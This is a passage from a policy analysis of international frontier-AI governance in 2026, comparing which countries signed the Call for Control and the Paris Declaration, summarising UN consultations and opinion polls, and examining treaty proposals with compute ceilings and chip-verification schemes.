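The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Canada and Australia also signed. The other seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No country in Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands was on the list.

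A second release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), confirms the count of 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Straits Times wrongly called Singapore the only Asian signatory; Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the UAE had also signed. France was not on the launch list, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported on 24 September that it had still not signed.

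*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list of signatories had grown to 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's 27 members, only eight of which had signed at launch.

If the North has about 50 of the UN's 193 members, roughly a quarter of northern states signed at launch, compared with one in 20 southern states. Three of the seven southern signatories (Singapore, Bahrain and the UAE) are high-income countries, and two others, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, are hard to classify as southern. The other two, Kenya and South Africa, are the clearest cases of developing countries that signed.

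These rates reflect how Støre and Stubb gathered the names as much as what governments think. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, Støre told The Wall Street Journal that when he contacted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, the reply came within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." A small country whose leader was not in touch with Oslo or Helsinki may not have known about the Call in time. Belize, for example, was not on the launch list, although its prime minister made an argument close to the Call's in a speech to the General Assembly.

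Interest in the Call grew after its launch. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about it, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), though attending did not amount to signing. Romania's foreign minister, whose country was not on the launch list, supported effective ways of preventing misuse and offered to share Romanian expertise. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested countries will study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The Call is still at an early stage, with no draft of the institution's powers and no date for negotiating them.

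### The states that stayed out

The United States rejects the idea behind the Call. In the week the Call launched, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump gave another reason after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

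This is close to the opposite of what Roussel and colleagues' model predicts, which is that a large lead makes a state more willing to pause. Trump was talking about working with China, not about a pause, so the remark doesn't refute the model. But it suggests that he sees an agreement as a risk to a lead, rather than as something a lead makes easier to accept.

China's absence is harder to interpret. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". The Irish Times concludes that Beijing, unlike Washington, does not oppose international oversight within the UN. But a consensus-based framework would let China block any limit it disliked. Fu also criticised Pax Silica for pressing countries to pick sides and said each should be free to choose its own AI suppliers, which would help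 Chinese companies.

Britain and France had no such objection. Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both leading states, though that also makes it harder to agree on a strong text. France had called the Security Council meeting on AI, where its foreign minister asked for worldwide governance of AI. ChannelNews suggested that governments such as these might prefer to lead their own initiative instead of signing someone else's, as France did seven weeks later.

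India did not sign either. The Call did not ask for a pause in research, so Indian officials' refusal to pause their country's research doesn't explain this. Its reason may have had more to do with its insistence on every nation's right to develop models, or with who was leading the initiative.

Singapore, which did sign, wants to go further. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change. The climate talks showed that states can easily join such a convention and postpone the argument over actual limits.

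### Two statements from Paris

France has hosted two meetings whose signatories can be compared with those of the Call. In February 2025, countries at an AI summit in Paris signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy lists China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Chile, Cambodia and Kenya among the signatories. The signatories promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to reliable information and working on transparency, and they looked forward to several more meetings. The United States and Britain declined to sign, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use*.

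The second text, of 9 November 2026, is more specific. The French presidency calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

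The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. They also promised to share information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Governments recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage abroad. Such laws could matter to follower states, which may be harmed by a model they did not help build.

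The companies came closest to promising restraint when they committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period in which the July incidents happened, which the Call's request for testing before deployment does not. But the commitment does not specify when the companies must use these mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth.

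The companies that signed also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this adds little in the United States, because federal testing there is voluntary. It could matter more abroad if a country such as India requires powerful models to pass tests before launch. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

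On open-weight models, the developers acknowledged only that people can remove a model's safeguards and that this matters. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open development. This wording suits Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, and spares developing countries the restriction that would hurt them most.

The next table shows how 12 countries responded to the three texts.

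| | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Call for Control at launch, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
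| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | No | Yes |

China, India, Brazil and Indonesia signed the general statement but not the two texts about controlling frontier models. This may mean that large developing countries lose interest as a text gets closer to limits. The difference could also come from who was asked, because a summit encourages everyone present to sign, whereas Støre and Stubb gathered names in advance. Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the Call as well, so the drop was not universal in the South.

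### Income, capability and alliances

Income predicts fairly well which countries signed. At least 15 of the Call's 20 countries are high-income. The Paris Declaration added four countries that had not been on the Call's launch list. Britain, France and Japan are rich, while Sierra Leone is one of the poorest countries in the world. Of the 24 countries that signed at least one of the 2026 texts, only Sierra Leone and Kenya are clearly poor.

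Poor countries have long been absent from international AI agreements, but not necessarily because they refused to join. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, about 60% of the UN's members, belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. UN News' *L'ONU s'efforce de combler un vide dangereux dans la gouvernance de l'IA* (2025) reports that only seven countries, all developed, belonged to all of them. Rich countries started many of these initiatives and have more officials to send to them. The UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 partly to give every country a place in the discussion, but its stated goals are safe systems, compatible rules and open innovation, not limits on development.

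Income is a poor predictor of which developing countries sign, and Cai and Guan's four types of southern country predict it no better. Among their examples, the UAE signed the Call but India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia did not. Singapore signed, unlike Indonesia and Malaysia, and Kenya signed, unlike Nigeria, Rwanda, Ghana and Senegal. Whether a government signed may depend less on its priorities and capability than on its leaders' contacts or on whether anyone in its foreign ministry was working on AI.

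The two states that lead in frontier AI signed neither of the 2026 texts. The Wall Street Journal observed that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not host the top companies. But two cases are weak evidence that having frontier AI makes a state less willing to accept limits, and the two governments gave different reasons for not signing. OpenAI and Anthropic also have far more frontier AI to restrict than any signatory government, yet both signed the Paris Declaration even though their own government did not.

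Among countries just behind the frontier, having an AI industry does not determine whether a government signs limits on AI. Canada and France each have companies that build large models, and both governments signed the Paris Declaration along with those companies. The UAE wants to build frontier models and signed the Call, while India has similar ambitions and signed neither document.

Eleven of the Call's 20 countries belong to NATO, the American-led military alliance, yet they signed a text whose main proposal Washington opposes. Two days before the launch, Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

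Most of China's partners were missing from the Call's launch list, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, which all helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. They may have followed Beijing's lead, or two European governments may not have invited them. Kazakhstan is again the exception. It joined Pax Silica, the Shanghai organisation and the Call within four months.

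South Africa and the UAE also belong to BRICS, whose leaders that same month reaffirmed a statement defending every country's right to develop AI. Both governments could support that statement and the Call without contradicting themselves, because neither text limits how capable a model may become. If a treaty set a compute threshold, they would have to choose between accepting that limit and defending an unrestricted right to develop AI.

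### What a signature costs

None of these texts counts as restraint by the test in the first section. A country that signed the Call can let its own developers and armed forces carry on as before, and most of the signatories have no frontier developers. They were asking for oversight of companies in the United States and China. The request is reasonable because they share the danger, but it is not evidence of what they would give up themselves.

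The same is true of the voluntary declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and of votes on weapons. A government whose army has no autonomous weapons (which can select and attack targets without a person's decision) loses nothing today by voting to limit them, and it gains if its enemies comply. Similarly, only states without nuclear weapons have signed the treaty banning them. Votes by countries that make or buy autonomous weapons are more informative, but votes on General Assembly resolutions bind nobody. The United States and China have so far offered only the unwritten Shenzhen understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

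A refusal to sign can be better evidence of a government's position on limits than a signature. A government that won't sign even a text that imposes no obligations probably expects the process to lead to something it opposes. Kratsios expressed that fear directly when he warned about dialogue that drifts towards governance. But France seems to have refused in September for reasons of prestige, so it is necessary to know why a state refused before counting its refusal as opposition to limits.

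American allies took some risk by signing, because it could annoy the Trump administration. Canada and Germany depend on the United States for defence and, as the June bar had shown, for access to the best models. Leaders who accepted that risk presumably care about oversight to some degree, but the risk was small compared with the cost of closing a data centre or cancelling a model.

Amodei suggested that the Security Council begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. The leading AI states might well accept that ban, because they have already promised not to make such weapons. For the same reason, their acceptance would be weak evidence that they would stop training a model they wanted.

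Better evidence will come when a signatory has to apply the limits it endorsed to AI development at home. Canada could require outside evaluation of Cohere's models, and France could require it of Mistral AI's, with the power to delay the release of any model that failed. The UAE could let inspectors into the Abu Dhabi campus, where a company might someday try to train a model that other countries had banned. Each country would give up money or control, and a rival could check whether it had.

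## What consultations and opinion surveys show

Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers invited anyone interested to submit their priorities. The replies allow a rough comparison of what governments and other respondents want from AI governance. Opinion surveys add the views of ordinary people, who rarely take part in consultations.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments discuss AI rules with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and opened it to every UN member, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its main product is a summary by two co-chairs, and it does not negotiate treaties. The co-chairs in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

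### Governments and everyone else

Organisations and individuals from all the UN's regional groups sent more than 1,500 submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity building, which means helping countries gain the skills, data and computing power to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. These results come from the UN's opening announcement, carried by IT-Online.

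The split looks smaller given how the consultation form worked. The form, which appears in the reply from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich economies, let respondents choose up to four of seven themes as priorities for urgent action, so they could choose both safety and capacity building. If 90 of 100 governments had chosen capacity building and 85 had chosen safety, capacity building would still have come first. None of the themes was a limit on AI development, so a group that wanted a moratorium and one that wanted better product testing would probably both have chosen "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

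Neither the announcement nor Tanner and colleagues' account of the same finding includes a breakdown by region or income. Respondents gave their region, so the UN could produce a regional one. Without that breakdown, the split could be between governments and other groups or between South and North. About three-quarters of UN members are developing countries, so capacity building could have come first among governments even if every northern government preferred safety. The other groups may have come mostly from rich countries, where more organisations have staff to write submissions. If each government sent only one submission, governments wrote at most 193, or about 13% of the total.

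Some southern groups want both help with AI and prohibitions on some of it. After the meeting, five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, set out joint demands in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked governments to support developing countries in building and governing AI, and to ban or suspend certain systems and uses, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That last ban could affect frontier models, although it depends on a model's capabilities, not its training compute. In its own earlier submission, GSA (2026), the alliance had asked for financing and a roadmap for capacity building.

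People chose whether to reply to the consultation, so the results describe groups that already follow AI policy. They can't show what share of any country's population, or even of its civil society, puts safety first.

### What the meeting in Geneva agreed on

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 participants in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to more than 4,200 in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The counts may differ because some measured registrations and others attendance. Whichever count is right, the meeting included many of the 118 countries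 that belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement. The first is that AI could do much for development if governments weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and benefit from it. The third is that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. The list does not include a pause or a limit on training.

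According to CADE, the summary also notes the importance of moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it.

The delegations disagreed about human rights, but only partly along North–South lines. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did so explicitly. In this account, universal access to AI technology was the only theme that might produce commitments. Delegates had much less to suggest about where governments could deal with AI development that threatened peace or security.

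These points of agreement are the co-chairs' observations, and governments did not vote on them. The United States took part only at working level, and its White House adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, told reporters that the risks were "very real" but that governments should manage them without stopping innovation. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when members are due to decide on "common understandings".

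### Excitement and worry

The surveys with the best samples from developing countries come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its *How People Around the World View AI* draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025. Pew surveyed Americans separately. In ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil, Pew's interviewers spoke to people face to face, so those without internet access could take part.

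Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, but only 16% were in South Korea. Worry about AI therefore doesn't simply rise with income. By June 2026, 52% of 3,488 American adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*.

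People in richer countries tend to know more about AI. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Many of the Indian and Kenyan answers are therefore first reactions to something respondents knew little about.

Gallup's results look more positive than Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Both results can be true, because a person who likes using AI but is uneasy about how fast it is spreading could count as positive for Gallup and as concerned for Pew. The two organisations also polled different sets of countries more than a year apart.

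The polling company Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately. Across 30 countries, an average of 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI and 53% were nervous about them (*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 2025). These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have felt both. Excitement tended to be higher where people expected AI to help the economy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) compares several surveys and finds South-East Asians consistently the most optimistic, and North Americans and Europeans more sceptical. South-East Asia's optimism can't be taken to represent the South as a whole, because the region includes rich Singapore and because Brazilians are among the most worried people in Pew's survey.

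### Trust in governments to regulate

Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 89% did in India, 74% in Indonesia, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports similar figures for trust in governments to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, with 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. The two sources nearly agree on Indonesia but differ by 13 points on the United States, so a small difference between two countries means little if their figures come from different surveys.

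People who trust their government to regulate AI don't necessarily want strict rules. Pew found that people who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in many countries the answers also depended on whether people supported the governing parties. An Indian who trusts the government might be content with either a firm law or no law. India's high level of trust suggests that its government could accept or refuse a limit without much public resistance.

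People trust foreign regulators less, though how much less depends on the regulator. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Indonesians and South Africans were more likely to trust China than the United States. If Washington and Beijing wrote an agreement alone, it would start with little public confidence in many countries, which is a practical reason to involve other states in drafting it.

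### Support for a pause

In September 2026 the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six rich countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) for the news outlet Politico, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It asked whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue, because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. Across the six countries, between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

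In all six countries, more people supported a pause than opposed it, but support passed 50% only in Britain, and by less than the margin of error. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* nevertheless described this as a majority for a pause. Between 55% and 65% of respondents also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

The wording probably affected the result. The first option combined satisfaction with current AI and fear of future AI, and people could agree with one part but not the other. The question also offered no middle option. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The timing may have mattered too, because the interviews followed the July break-ins and a series of warnings from the industry.

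The Public First poll did not include China or any developing country. The nearest survey from a wider group of countries, Ipsos (2026), found by contrast that respondents in 21 countries preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it might disrupt. But Google paid for that survey, and the question was about jobs and businesses, not catastrophe. Someone could want AI to transform offices and still want a cap on frontier training. None of the results described here measures support for a treaty.

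### Samples and costs

Surveys that recruit people online miss much of the population in poorer countries, and the people they reach tend to be more urban and better educated. Suppose 60% of internet users in Nigeria, where 41% of people use the internet, are excited about AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. An online survey would put national excitement at 60%, although the true figure would be 42%. In the Google survey, over half of respondents in each of 20 of the 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year. That could not be true of the whole population in a country such as Kenya, where 35% of people are online.

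Pew's face-to-face interviews avoid this problem, but its medians give each country equal weight, so Greece counts as much as India, which has more than a hundred times as many people.

A harder problem is that most of these questions include no trade-offs, so people can support a pause without considering more expensive services, lost jobs or a weaker position against a rival. Public First partly addressed this by asking about international competition. In several countries, a majority said they would accept falling behind in AI in return for a safer approach. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. But almost half of these Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some of them may have favoured a pause only if China paused too.

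A useful survey in developing countries would need separate questions about a ceiling on frontier training and a ban on open-weight models. A Kenyan farmer might reasonably accept the ceiling and reject the ban, but a single question about "slowing AI" wouldn't capture that difference.

### Whether opinion has moved governments

There is little direct evidence that public opinion has changed any government's position. Digi24 treats the Public First poll results as a warning to governments of a political backlash if they fail to control AI. The clearest shift it describes came from Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, who gave a speech backing a more cautious pace and inviting the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could help. But she spoke the week before the poll was reported, and her stated reason was that the people building the technology had been clear about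 the danger. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU had postponed its AI law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months earlier that summer.

Support for a pause also did not predict which of the six governments signed the Call for Control a few days after the interviews. Support was highest in Britain, which did not sign, and lowest in Germany, which did. They differed by only about six points, so other considerations, such as Britain's plans for the G20, could easily have outweighed the difference.

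In the United States, worry about AI grew for five years while federal testing of new models remained voluntary. Trump did speak more favourably of safety rules in November than in September, but nobody can separate the effect of the polls from that of the July break-ins, appeals from company heads and his talks with Xi. When India's government turned towards regulation in October 2026, its IT secretary mentioned the more explicit debate about existential risk. Public pressure is a less likely explanation, because only one Indian adult in seven had heard a lot about AI a year earlier.

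## Limits and verification in proposed agreements

The most detailed plans for limiting frontier AI come from researchers, not governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban large training runs outright. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow them unless evaluators judged the risk unacceptable. Both plans need the United States and China to join and to be able to check each other's use of AI chips.

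### A ban above a fixed ceiling

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI, a Californian organisation, thinks AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. The agreement would last, possibly for decades, until governments judged that the dangers had passed. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

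The MIRI draft limits the number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Anyone may use up to 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) without telling anybody. Developers need advance approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody may use more. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, since people have already downloaded many of them.

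Developers have already passed this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. The researchers chose a low figure because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and because improving algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute. People could keep using existing models under the agreement.

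To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a facility declared to a new technical body. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

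Better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra compute, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover research on making general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, training across many small sites, and improving AI chips. Medical diagnosis and other specific applications stay legal. The researchers call the restrictions narrow, but the main chip companies employ about a million people and depend on making each generation of chips better than the last.

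If a country broke the rules, others could start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, even in a country that had never joined. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The United States and China could hardly threaten each other this way without risking nuclear war, so the threat would apply mostly to weaker states.

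The two countries would also start as the only members of the executive council, which decides by consensus. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the council's approval, so under the current text, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. That is a serious gap in an agreement meant for rivals who distrust each other. Permanent inspectors at declared sites and each side's own spying would only partly fill it.

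The researchers also outline gradual steps toward the full agreement, starting with joint declarations, then secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but the two governments have not agreed to give notice of training runs.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the wider case for such a treaty. That case depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt one now, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues far less fully for these two claims. The MIRI draft answers part of this criticism by arguing that waiting is risky because once a dangerous model exists,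 governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

### A limit that depends on assessed risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. This treaty also has a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers checks instead of a ban. Government AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model periodically during development, and accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

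Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold. In the treaty proposals they reviewed, the threshold (or the lowest one, if there are several tiers) ranges from 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a day, to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI law uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶. Both rules impose duties on developers of large models but let them continue training, so they are a weak precedent for a ban at a much lower threshold.

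The conditional treaty depends on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and nobody knows how to build reliable ones. Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Under the treaty, the institutes have to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so whether a model is stopped could depend mostly on how strict the institute is. An institute may also get deep access only to models built in its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, knowing that ordering a pause might give the other side the lead.

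A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, because anyone with access to the records can calculate how much compute a run used. But it also bans many harmless models.

### One training run under both plans

Suppose a company in India plans to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes about six calculations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the run needs 6 × 50 billion × 5 trillion, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 1,000 H100 chips, at the efficiency the MIRI draft assumes, the run would take about two and a half weeks.

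The run is 50% over the MIRI ceiling. If the company cut the training text to 3 trillion tokens, the run would use 9 × 10²³ FLOP and the company could apply for approval. It would have to show its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Under the conditional treaty, how the run is treated would depend on where the institutes set the threshold.

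| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty, threshold at 10²³ | Conditional treaty, threshold at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Allowed, with audits | Allowed, without audits |
| Smaller run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval | Allowed, with audits | Allowed, without audits |
| Who could stop the smaller run | Either inspector, or the technical body | The safety institutes, through India's government | Nobody under the treaty |
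| What outsiders would see | Code, data and copies of the model | The model, and the company's security and risk procedures | The amount of compute, if the company rented it |

India's foreign minister has said that every nation has a right to develop its own models. Under the MIRI draft, India would face the same ceiling as the two leading states, but only those two could refuse permission for a training run below it. India would probably find that power harder to accept than the ceiling.

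Most AI projects in developing countries are too small for either plan to affect them. A ministry could train an existing 100-billion-parameter open-weight model on about 17 billion tokens of local text before reaching 10²² FLOP. It could then run the model on one server with eight H100s, which the MIRI draft would not require it to declare.

### Counting chips and declaring data centres

Verification would start with a count of existing chips. Few companies make AI chips, so their sales records show where most of the chips went. The MIRI draft sets a timetable for finding the clusters, starting with the largest. This timetable can be compared with how quickly each cluster could exceed the ceiling.

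| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Found by | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Every cluster except the very largest would come under monitoring at about the time it could complete a forbidden run. The largest are the easiest to find, because satellites can detect their power lines and heat. But the timetable conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline, which applies to every cluster above 16 H100s.

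Smuggled chips are a bigger problem because their sales records are missing or false. A hidden data centre with 29,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for chips smuggled into China, could reach the ceiling in about ten hours.

Once countries have declared their data centres, inspectors can compare the declarations with what they find. They would count the chips, check serial numbers and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up these measures within two years. (Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft.)

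### Confirming what the chips are doing

Chips in a declared data centre could still be training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators log every job their chips run, and that inspectors use a data centre both sides trust to rerun a sample of those jobs. Such a data centre may be hard to create because each side would fear that it could leak their secrets.

A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. A group of 128 chips with a slow link to the outside could therefore serve users but not usefully join a large training run. Measuring electricity use is easier to defeat, since a cheat could slow its training by 20% to make it look like ordinary use.

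*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Inspectors could use the evidence to check an operator's declarations, but the method cannot find undeclared chips.

Any of these methods would have to be thorough. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days of computing time, about 4% of a month. To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the centre's work each month, and even more if a violator spread the run over a longer period.

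| Method | What it would show | Readiness, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, chip counts and satellite images | Where chips are | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Whether chips are leaving | Under 2 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That chips cannot train together at scale | Small changes to existing technology |
| Signals that locate a chip remotely | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | 2–4 years |
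| A secure processor sealed in a box with each chip | What a chip is doing | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to install |
| New chips with the same security built in | What a chip is doing | 3–5 years |

These estimates assume that somebody does the work. The MIRI draft reports no known significant progress, as of late 2025, on monitoring built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors inside data centres, the form of checking that governments and companies are likely to resent most.

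### Surprise inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors also need a way to look for hidden sites. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit them to a suspected site. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year, which is few for a country the size of the United States or China.

Informants could help direct those visits. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, and only a few hundred may be critical to frontier work, so a secret project would struggle to recruit experts without anyone noticing. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would interview researchers, and people who reported violations would be offered asylum. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and both have precedents. But an engineer who exposed a secret military project to a rival country would take an enormous risk, whatever protections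 the treaty included.

### How governments could lose the ability to enforce limits

Even if these methods would work now, they might not in a few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make it very hard or impossible for governments to restrain AI. Barnett, another co-author of the MIRI draft, considers some of them reversible, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors. Others are almost impossible to undo, because nobody can erase knowledge of a better algorithm or recall a published model.

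More efficient training could make a compute threshold ineffective even if inspectors found every large data centre. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in a week. At the highest rate, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team argued for in December 2025, the same reduction would take less than 14 months.

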